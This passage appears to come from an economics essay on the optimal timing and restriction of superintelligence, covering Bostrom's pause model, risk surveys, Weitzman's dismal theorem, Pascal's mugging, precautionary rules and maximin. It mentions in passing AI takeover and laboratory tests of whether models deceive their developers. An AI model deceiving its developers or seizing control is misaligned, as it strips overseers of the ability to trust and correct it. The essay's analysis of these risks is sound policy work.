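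Bostrom advises developing the system quickly and then being slow to deploy it. In his model, if the system is ready today and the risk is 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and cuts the risk to about 10.5%. Another year would remove only about half a percentage point more. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause is between a few months and a few years.

Hurrying to build the system is much riskier advice than pausing before launch. In one scenario, the system is five years away and research until then reduces the risk by 5% a year. If the planner could skip those five years, the best plan would be to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%. Without the rush, the launch would come after about 5.8 years at a risk of 9.4%. Hurrying therefore brings the launch forward by four and a half years and adds about one percentage point of risk, but only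 if the developer actually pauses. A developer who hurried and then could not pause would launch at the full 20% risk.

The rapid progress at the start of the pause is also an assumption, as uncertain as the effectiveness of safety spending in Jones's model.

A fixed pause is worse than one that depends on test results. Bostrom models a planner who thinks the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. The planner tests the system each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because systems that keep passing can launch early. Testing helps in all eight of his scenarios, though by less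 than 4%, partly because he assumes the tests are rare and weak.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that even a well-timed pause could go wrong. For example, developers might carry on in secret or in other countries. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, lifting it could bring a sudden and more dangerous leap in AI capabilities.

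A short pause could also become permanent. In principle the timing rule prevents this, because it sets a level of risk at which to launch, and a planner who recalculates a year later is a year closer to that level. But Bostrom warns that officials could keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off.

### The old, the young and the worst off

The best launch date depends on a person's age. Someone aged 80 has roughly a 5% chance of dying within the year. By the timing rule, with safety progress at 10% a year, this person should accept any launch risk below about a third. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so an early launch would not yet make this person any safer. If only a longer life matters, the 20-year-old should wait roughly 25 years, until ageing is a larger danger than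 the launch.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would bring the launch forward, because people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and those near death cannot wait for a safer one. He says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, so their youth is not a reason for a later date.

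The conclusion would change if about seventy years were already a full life. The old would then gain little from living longer, while an early launch might deprive the young of years they could otherwise expect. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

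Concern for relatives probably makes little difference to the average preferred launch date. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

The simple test does not account for who gains and who dies. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people would pass the test if the remaining 3% lived slightly more than 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call that an atrocity. Bostrom replies that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. That is a good reason to reject the certain killing, but it also means that average life expectancy cannot be the only test of a launch.

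The gains might be just as unequal. If only one person in ten received the new treatments, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 20% risk and $r$ at 10%, the best wait would be only 2.6 years, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives without receiving the treatments. He acknowledges that the country or company behind the launch might gain more than others, but leaves the question out of the paper. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that the model omits the possibility that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death.

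### If the longer lives do not come

Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years for life expectancy conservative because it leaves out more exotic possibilities, such as copying minds into computers. His critics object that he assumes the treatments will work. In the basic model, this assumption matters less than it seems because the possible gain is so large. Even a 10% chance that the treatments work gives an average life expectancy of 176 years, and so a wait of 2.6 years. The wait would be longer if the treatments were only modestly successful. If they raised everyone's life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, it would be 11 years.

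Jones's model, in which AI at most doubles life expectancy, also supports a long pause once it includes the option to wait. Bostrom mentions an extension by Houlden (2024) that adds the safety gained from pausing or investment. With Jones's figures of 2 for $\gamma$, 10% growth and halved mortality, society would accept a 29% risk if the choice were now or never. If the risk fell at 10% a year during a pause, society should wait until the risk reached about 5%. That would take nearly 14 years from a starting risk of 20%.

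Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Critics complain that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he considers many possible rates of safety progress. He does calculate that if death rates fell to 1/1400 as soon as a superintelligence was ready for deployment, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years in the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50%.

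In reply to the critics, Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but says technical progress has been slow so far. He thinks weaker AI systems might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late. It is also a reason to restrict superintelligence without restricting medical AI, since fewer people would die during a pause if ordinary medicine cured more diseases.

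### Counting future generations

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it counts only people now alive. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the web version, says the paper ignores much of what those people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, compares the paper's view to that of someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care how many others die, and finds both equally unattractive as a basis for policy. He adds that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

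Bostrom replies that this view may be one part of a more plausible view, though he does not endorse it as the whole of ethics. He also points out that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka answers that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct. Habryka is right, and the difference greatly affects how long the pause should last.

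One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case in the paper's table.

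A planner who cares only about humanity's survival would ignore ordinary deaths during the pause, because new generations replace those who die. Waiting is still dangerous, since a nuclear war or an engineered plague might end humanity first and a safe superintelligence could help prevent such disasters. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these dangers against the risk of the launch. The planner should wait as long as the chance of surviving the launch grows faster, in proportion, than the other dangers reduce the chance of lasting until then. If the launch risk falls steadily at a rate $r$ and the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is $h$, the planner should launch at

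$$P^{*}=\frac{h}{h+r}$$

This is Bostrom's rule with extinction in place of individual death and no danger after a successful launch. The table assumes a starting risk of 20% that falls at 10% a year.

| What the planner counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 4 months |
| Lives of people now alive, actual death rate | 0.8%, rising slowly | 7% to 8% | about 10 years |
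| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years |

Most people care about both their own lives and humanity's future, so their preferred wait would fall between these rows. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if it lowers existential risk.

A planner who counts future generations would still launch eventually, and not always at a tiny risk. If other dangers carried a 0.3% yearly risk of extinction, the planner would accept a launch risk of about 3%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish developers should accept larger risks, so sharing safety techniques with them may not always make humanity safer. A technique that cuts the risk from 40% to 19% might lead such a developer to launch immediately, while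 a planner concerned with humanity's survival would use it and keep waiting.

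## When the probability or size of the catastrophe is unknown

Under Bostrom's timing rule, with actual death rates and a launch risk that falls at 10% a year, it is best to wait about ten years if the risk starts at 20% and to launch immediately if it starts at 5%. Some well-informed people estimate the risk at 20% and some at 5%, and others give estimates anywhere from zero to near certainty.

### Where the estimates come from

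Most of the probability estimates come from surveys. In one of the largest, from 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The survey also asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. That answer should have been no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Many respondents were probably giving a rough impression.

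The estimate also depends on who answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap.

Forecasters tend to give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and 3% among AI specialists. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the mean estimate in February 2025 was 9% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI accounting for about 8 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. Metaculus forecasters compete for points, which would be worthless after extinction, so they lose nothing if they wrongly predict survival.

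The newest figures come from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. That narrow range is weak evidence that the answers are accurate, because the models learned from much of the same text.

Prominent individuals disagree far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% for the safety researcher Paul Christiano and 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists about 50% for Hinton and 0% for Yann LeCun. Such lists also mix estimates for different events. The 10% to 25% usually credited to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong"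 for civilisation, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him. That could include disasters people would recover from.

Others estimate the probability by breaking the argument for catastrophe into steps. In Growiec and Prettner's four-step scenario, the chance of doom is 1.4% if every step is set at 20%, 19% at 50%, and 61% at 80%. Splitting up the question shows where people disagree, but somebody still has to supply the four probabilities. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2025 study by Severin Field, who found two camps among AI experts, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't.

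### Why past data cannot settle the number

Insurers estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but nobody has launched a superintelligence, so there are no comparable records. A failure would also leave nobody to record it. The first few safe launches would provide little evidence of safety. After $n$ independent trials without an accident, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the risk per trial is below about $3/n$. Showing that the risk was under 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 safe launches of equally dangerous systems.

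Smaller accidents and laboratory tests provide evidence, for instance about whether models deceive their developers. But to estimate the probability of extinction from that evidence, someone has to judge how such behaviour will change in far more capable systems and how people will respond.

Whether the disagreement affects the decision depends on how much of the risk the $600 billion delay would remove. If it would remove a hundredth, the risk has to be at least 1.8% for the delay to achieve the break-even cut of 0.018 percentage points. The delay therefore passes the test at the researchers' median of 5% and fails at the superforecasters' 0.38%. If it would remove a tenth of the risk, it passes at both.

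### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that extreme outcomes deserve more weight in an analysis when the data provide little information about them, and proved a result he called the "dismal theorem".

His argument starts with the growth of consumption between now and the distant future, measured on a logarithmic scale. If growth follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation, very large falls are so unlikely that they hardly matter. But people have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data, and this uncertainty makes large falls more likely, by a factor that increases with the size of the fall. Suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A fall of 4 units or more then has a probability of 1.1%, three times as high as if the standard deviation were known to be 1.5.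 For a fall of 8 units or more, the probability is more than 300 times as high.

Weitzman lets the width be arbitrarily large, which produces a fat tail. The probability density of a fall of size $z$ shrinks only in proportion to $z^{-m}$, where $m$ is larger when people have more data or prior knowledge.

Meanwhile, people who have almost nothing value an extra unit of consumption enormously. In the usual utility formula, that value is $C^{-\gamma}$, which is $e^{\gamma z}$ after a fall of size $z$. The expected value of an extra unit therefore contains the integral

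$$\int^{\infty} e^{\gamma z}\,z^{-m}\,dz$$

which is infinite for any positive $\gamma$ and any finite $m$. With $\gamma$ at 2 and $m$ at 10, moving from a fall of 10 to a fall of 20 divides the probability density by about 1,000 but multiplies the value of an extra unit by about 485 million. More data raises $m$ and postpones the point at which the exponential takes over, but never prevents it.

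Taken literally, the result means that society should give up nearly everything it has to make the future even slightly safer, but Weitzman didn't recommend that. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of climate change can't be trusted if it leaves out the extreme cases. His very rough estimate was a 5% chance that the planet would eventually warm by more than 10°C.

### Putting a limit on the loss

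Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs two strong assumptions, that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero and that the tail is fat enough. In his simplified version, the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to $c^k$, and expected utility is finite whenever $k+2 > \gamma$. For example, it is finite when $k = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 2.5$, even though the tail is fat, but infinite when $k = 1$ and $\gamma = 3.5$.

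Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, disputed the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Zero consumption usually means death, and people would pay a great deal to avoid death, but not an infinite amount. If the value of an extra unit has an upper limit, its expected value is finite too.

Weitzman had imposed such a limit himself. He assumed that consumption has a floor, which depends on how much people would pay to survive. If survival is worth $V$ years of consumption and $\gamma$ is 2, the floor is $1/(1+V)$ of today's consumption. He suggested that $V$ might be about 100 for one person's life and much higher for civilisation.

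Pindyck's model shows how much the choice of $V$ matters. He compares two probability distributions for global warming, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 20°C is 1.7% with the fat tail and 0.0045% with the thin one. Warming of $T$ degrees cuts consumption to $1/(1+T)$ of its current level. Combining his distributions with Weitzman's floor gives these expected values for an extra unit of consumption, where today's value is 1:

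| Value of survival, in years of consumption | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| 100 | 63 | 13.0 |
| 1,000 | 298 | 13.0 |
| No limit | infinite | 13.0 |

With a fat tail, the answer is finite but depends almost entirely on $V$. The top row also shows that a thin tail can justify more action than a fat one, because it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. Pindyck concludes that a government can learn little just from knowing whether a tail is fat or thin.

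Weitzman had expected this reply. He wrote that anyone can remove the infinity by imposing a bound, but the result is a large number that depends on a bound nobody understands. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. He and his critics hardly disagree about what happens once the loss is bounded.

The infinite result doesn't arise for AI if extinction is the worst that can happen and has a finite price, such as the $3,400 trillion for all American lives. Choosing $V$ is still difficult because people disagree about the price of a life and whether to count future generations. Outcomes worse than death would need a higher bound.

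Nordhaus adds that Weitzman's model contains no policies. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes would not affect the choice between policies, however much they added to the expected loss. He also looked for fat tails in the economic history of 188 countries and found that even their worst slumps were not severe enough for the theorem to apply. This is somewhat reassuring about climate change, but those records include no event like an AI takeover.

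### Several catastrophes at once

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be a mistake for a government facing several possible catastrophes to run a cost-benefit test on each one separately and pay for every measure that passes. A government might do this if it agreed with a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

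In their example, two disasters are certain to strike in the future unless people avert them, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future. There is no discounting, and $\gamma$ is 2, so consuming $c$ gives satisfaction $-1/c$.

| Disasters averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
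| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert either disaster, so each measure, which costs 35%, passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But once they have paid to avert one disaster, they would give up only 33% of what is left to avert the other, so they should avert only one.

Starting with the worst disaster can still lead to the wrong choice. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, people would pay half their consumption to avert a large disaster and three eighths to avert either of two smaller ones. Averting the large one would cost a third of consumption, and averting each smaller one would cost a fifth. If people could avert only one, they should choose the large one. Averting all three would be better than that, but the best plan is to avert only the two smaller ones.

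Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that benefits add while costs multiply. Let $w_i$ be the share of consumption that people would give up to avert disaster $i$ and $\tau_i$ the share that it costs, and define

$$B_i=(1-w_i)^{1-\gamma}-1 \qquad K_i=(1-\tau_i)^{1-\gamma}-1$$

The best set of disasters to avert is the one that maximises

$$\frac{1+\sum B_i}{\prod(1+K_i)}$$

With log utility, the separate tests give the right answer. The further $\gamma$ rises above 1, the fewer disasters people should avert, because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful.

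Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven disasters, not including AI, using figures they call rough. Averting "mega-viruses" would cost 2% of consumption for ever, and with $\gamma$ at 2, people would pay up to 15.9%. Averting nuclear terrorism would cost 3%, and they would pay up to 8.6%. If a government has already paid for both, the rule supports an AI measure that costs 2% of consumption for ever only if people would pay at least 2.6% for it on its own. With $\gamma$ at 4, that threshold rises to 6.6%. For a ban that costs 20%, the threshold is 24% with $\gamma$ at 2 and 39% with $\gamma$ at 4.

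Society can therefore fund AI safety research alongside measures against pandemics and nuclear attack, because each costs little compared with what it protects. A permanent ban that gave up a large part of future consumption would compete much more with those measures for resources.

These figures are only a guide, because the model's disasters can happen repeatedly and leave survivors. Martin and Pindyck treat the death of a given share of the population as equivalent to losing at least five times that share of consumption. That equivalence can't hold if more than a fifth of people die, since nobody can lose more than all their consumption.

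Preventing extinction from AI is also worth less if something else may kill everyone anyway, but this effect is probably small. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that the risk of extinction by 2100 was about one in six from all causes and one in ten from AI. The remaining risk of about 7% from other causes would lower the value of removing the AI risk by at most about 7%.

A single measure can reduce more than one danger. A rule that stopped AI models from helping people design pathogens would also lower the risk of a pandemic. Martin and Pindyck treat such related dangers as one disaster with one cost.

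### Averaging the estimates

A planner who has several estimates of a probability can average them, weighting each by how credible it seems. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 90%. If all ten are equally credible, the average is 9.9%, although the median is 1%. A minority of high estimates also raises the researchers' mean to 16.2%, more than three times their median.

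For a one-off decision based on expected value, the average is the right number to use, because a one-in-ten chance that the pessimist is right adds 9 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, and the median would ignore this. But the average depends heavily on the weights. If the planner gave the pessimist a weight of 1% instead of 10%, the average would fall to 1.9%.

Averaging estimates from different studies can also waste information. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Nordhaus objected that independent studies should be pooled, which narrows the uncertainty. In his example, one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, and averaging their upper limits gives a figure more than fifteen times too high. He accepted that averaging would be correct if all the studies used the same data. Opinions about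 AI are closer to that case, since most experts have read the same arguments and seen the same systems. If a thousand experts agreed on a 5% risk, that would be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent measurements.

### Giving extra weight to the worse estimates

Many people don't treat a vague probability like a precise one. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In a widely used model by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005), a planner ranks options by

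$$\sum_i q_i\,\phi(U_i)$$

Here $U_i$ is an option's expected utility if estimate $i$ is right, and $q_i$ is the credibility of that estimate. The function $\phi$ flattens out as utility rises, so the planner gives extra weight to the estimates on which the option does badly. (Giving all the weight to the worst estimate would be a form of maximin.)

Suppose three equally credible estimates put the risk from AI at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, and the $600 billion delay would remove 1/500 of that risk. The average risk is 7%, so the delay removes 0.014 percentage points and fails the test. If the planner gives half the weight to the highest estimate, the average rises to 10.3%, so the delay removes 0.021 points and passes.

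Ambiguity aversion can also count against a restriction, because the effects of a restriction are uncertain too. Suppose a delay may either cut the risk by 0.1 points or raise it by 0.05 points by letting a careless rival take the lead. At even odds, the expected cut is 0.025 points, and the delay passes the test. If ambiguity aversion puts two thirds of the weight on the worse estimate, the expected cut is zero, and the delay fails. Advocates of caution often apply the extra weight only to the dangers of AI, which assumes they know what the restriction would do.

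A more basic objection to ambiguity aversion is that a government that gives pessimistic estimates more weight than it thinks they deserve will, by its own best judgement, save fewer lives for its money. Ambiguity aversion is easier to defend as a way of testing a decision. In the example with three estimates, the delay passes the cost-benefit test once the 20% estimate has a weight of a little over 40%, instead of a third. People can then argue about whether that estimate deserves that much weight.

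### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else. Nordhaus imagines a government that could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption nears zero, the government should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in $10^{20}$ or far smaller.

The same thing happens with finite losses if future people count in full. Suppose humanity's future might contain $10^{16}$ lives, each valued at $10 million. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth 10,000 lives, or $100 billion. Almost anyone could claim an effect of that size for a favourite policy, and nobody could refute it. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, or "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a mugger with no weapon talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an astronomical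 reward.

One answer is to limit the size of the loss used in the calculation. If the loss is valued at $3,400 trillion, cutting the risk by one in a trillion is worth only $3,400. This limit keeps tiny probabilities from determining policy, but does so by leaving out most of the future or discounting it heavily. People who think every future life matters equally will see that as avoiding the question.

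Another answer is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. But anyone can divide a large risk into small ones. A 1% risk of catastrophe might consist of a thousand scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a planner who ignored each of them would ignore the whole risk. The threshold also has to apply to the total risk, not to the amount by which one policy reduces it. Otherwise nobody would have a reason to make a small contribution to a large reduction.

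Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of weighing tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes has an implausible consequence. Their argument uses a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the last but a vastly larger prize. Someone who always accepts the next gamble ends up preferring a minute chance of an enormous prize to a good life for certain. Someone who stops must at some point turn down an immensely better prize to avoid a trivial drop in the odds. The only other option is to have circular preferences.

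A more practical reply is that far-fetched possibilities exist on both sides. A restriction might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity from AI, but AI might have a similar chance of saving humanity from an asteroid. Without evidence that one is more likely than the other, neither is a reason to act. This reply fails once there is even a little evidence favoring one side, because a slight difference in probability can decide the matter when the stakes are large enough.

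The case for restricting AI doesn't have to rest on probabilities like these. The researchers' median of 5% is higher than many risks that governments already regulate, and the $600 billion delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 5,700. Nordhaus suggests a check, which he illustrates with building rules near an earthquake fault. The analyst first ignores earthquakes rarer than once in a century, then includes once-in-a-thousand-year ones, and so on, to see whether the best rule keeps changing. An analyst could do the same for AI by adding less and less likely scenarios, valuing only the lives of people now alive. A restriction that looks justified only once the analyst includes a one-in-a-billion danger would be worth about $3.4 million if it removed that danger completely.

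## Precautionary and catastrophe-first rules

A cost-benefit test multiplies each loss by its probability, and for an AI catastrophe that probability is largely a guess. Some people therefore prefer rules that rely less on probabilities or ignore them. The best known is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against serious harm before there is proof of it. Under other rules, a government judges each option by its worst outcome, or sets a limit on risk that no benefit can override.

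### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes from West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Its most widely quoted version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Principle 15 bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against "serious or irreversible damage". This version is weak because it rules out only one reason for inaction. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers such versions sensible. An AI regulator who followed Principle 15 could not reject a pause merely because nobody had proved that AI was dangerous, but could still reject one that cost too much.

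In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists agreed on a much stronger version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out. It does not mention cost, and the harm need not be serious or irreversible. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, also describes a "super-strong" version, under which a government forbids an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. No number of safe launches could show that advanced AI carries zero risk, so for advanced AI this version amounts to a permanent ban.

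The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that a government can shift the burden of proof without demanding certainty, by asking for proof of safety up to a set standard. Companies that must show their products are safe have a reason to look for dangers, which they may prefer not to know about if they can sell until someone else proves harm. This is an advantage for AI, since developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. But the result depends almost entirely on the standard, because requiring developers to show that a risk is below 5% is a very different policy from requiring them to show it is below 0.01%.

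The European Union's treaties make precaution a basis of its environmental policy. The United States has never adopted it as a general rule. In 2002 John Graham, then head of the White House office that reviews regulations, compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law could in theory require precautionary regulation of AI because scientists disagree about its threat to humanity.

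### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. The principle therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. For example, strict rules on new medicines protect people from harmful drugs but keep sick people waiting for good ones. Applied to AI, the principle forbids both deployment, because it might kill everyone, and a ban, because it might leave people to die of diseases that AI would have cured.

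Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, they tend to assume that nature is benign, and they fear hazards that come easily to mind. People who died of cancer during an AI pause would also have died in a world without AI, so few people would see them as victims of the pause.

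Some philosophers think that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to help them, and that deaths caused by an AI it licensed therefore count for more than deaths from diseases it failed to cure. This is a serious argument for caution, but it supports a ban less than it seems to, because a government that stops a willing patient from using a treatment is interfering with that patient, which is worse than failing to help.

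In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson proposed an explanation for the paralysis. He observed that versions of the precautionary principle share a structure. They require a certain remedy if an activity might do a certain kind of damage and the evidence for this meets a certain standard. If the damage is catastrophe and the standard is mere possibility, the principle forbids its own remedy, because it is always possible that the remedy will cause a catastrophe too. Manson challenged supporters of precaution to come up with a version that avoids this problem.

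Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, largely succeeds. A regulator first chooses a safety target, then the least demanding standard of evidence under which the principle does not also count against its own remedy. Steel calls this requirement consistency. The regulator then chooses the cheapest remedy that meets it.

Suppose the target is to avoid extinction, and the standard is that most experts find the danger credible. If they find it credible that AI could cause extinction but not that a one-year pause could cause it, the regulator can order the pause. If they also find it credible that a pause would let a reckless developer take the lead and destroy humanity, the regulator has to demand stronger evidence or find another remedy. If mandatory testing would meet the target just as well as a ban would, the regulator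 should choose testing because it costs less.

This answers Sunstein's objection, though the regulator ends up comparing the dangers on each side much as a cost-benefit analyst would. Steel's supporters also point out that Sunstein attacks an unusually crude version of the precautionary principle, in which any risk calls for regulation and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Those risks were not equal for asbestos, where governments waited too long for proof, but they may be closer for technologies with large benefits. The OECD's *The PP as a regulatory approach* warns that failing to deploy some energy technologies could do major long-term harm.

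A regulator without numerical probabilities can still use cost-benefit analysis, because a break-even calculation, like the one for the $600 billion delay, needs no estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Steel goes too far in arguing that such a regulator should not use cost-benefit analysis because the analysis might lead to inaction.

### Narrower principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm

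Sunstein accepted a limited form of precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. This is the same idea as the option value of waiting, so it supports an AI pause only if someone will learn something useful during the pause.

Sunstein's other principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gives two reasons. The first is that people underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, which is a reason to do the cost-benefit analysis properly rather than replace it. The second is that sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe, and in those cases he thinks regulators may do best to follow maximin.

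### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A government following a related rule, minimax regret, chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances.

Suppose a government can let AI developers proceed, make them release AI in stages, or ban it. The payoffs are invented.

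| Option | AI is safe | AI is unsafe | Expected value if the chance of "unsafe" is 5% | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 45 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stage | 80 | −200 | 66 | −200 | 200 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A government that maximises expected value would let developers proceed if the probability of "unsafe" were below about 2.4%, choose staging if it were between about 2.4% and 29%, and ban AI if it were higher. A government using maximin would choose the ban, because nothing worse than 0 can happen under it. A government using minimax regret would also choose the ban, because its maximum regret would be 100, the gain it might miss, compared with 200 for staging.

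A government following maximin would still ban AI if the benefits of safe AI were a thousand times larger. A government following minimax regret would switch to staging as soon as the benefits more than doubled, because missing them would then be worse than losing 200.

Minimax regret has its own weakness, which is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice among the others. Suppose the government could also run a crash programme that yields 250 if AI is safe and −5,000 if it is not. Nobody would choose it, since its greatest regret is 5,000 and its expected value is negative. But adding it raises the ban's greatest regret from 100 to 250, while staging's stays at 200, so the government would switch from the ban to staging.

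Γ-maximin is a compromise between maximin and expected value, and Stewart (2025) counts it among the cautious rules in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (the Γ is unrelated to utility curvature). The government lists every probability it considers credible, works out each option's expected value under the probability least favourable to that option, and chooses the option with the highest result. If credible estimates of "unsafe" run from 0.38% to 20%, staging is worth at least 24 and the government should choose it. If they run up to 46%, staging could be worth −49 and the government should choose the ban. The debate is then about which estimates are credible, which is easier to argue about than the exact probability.

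### Adding another danger

The table leaves out the possibility that AI would prevent another disaster, such as a pandemic. Suppose in this case proceeding yields 100, staging yields −100 because help arrives late, and a ban yields −1,000.

| Option | AI is safe | AI is unsafe | AI would avert another disaster | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
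| Stage | 80 | −200 | −100 | −200 | 200 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,100 |

Maximin and minimax regret now both lead to staging. Neither rule uses probabilities, so the new column changes their result however unlikely the other disaster is. The column makes little difference to expected value. If the chance of the other disaster is 1% and the chance of "unsafe" is still 5%, staging falls from 66 to 64, proceeding stays at 45 and the ban falls from 0 to −10.

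Under these rules, the decision depends on which dangers the government lists. Someone who wants a ban can leave out the dangers that AI might prevent, and an opponent of the ban can include them. It is also easy to add a danger that removes the advantage of a staged release. If thieves could steal the model during a limited release and use it to cause a loss of 1,000, every option would have the same worst outcome and maximin could not choose between them, which is a numerical example of the paralysis Sunstein describes. This is a particular problem when the feared harm is extinction, because an asteroid could kill everyone under any AI policy.

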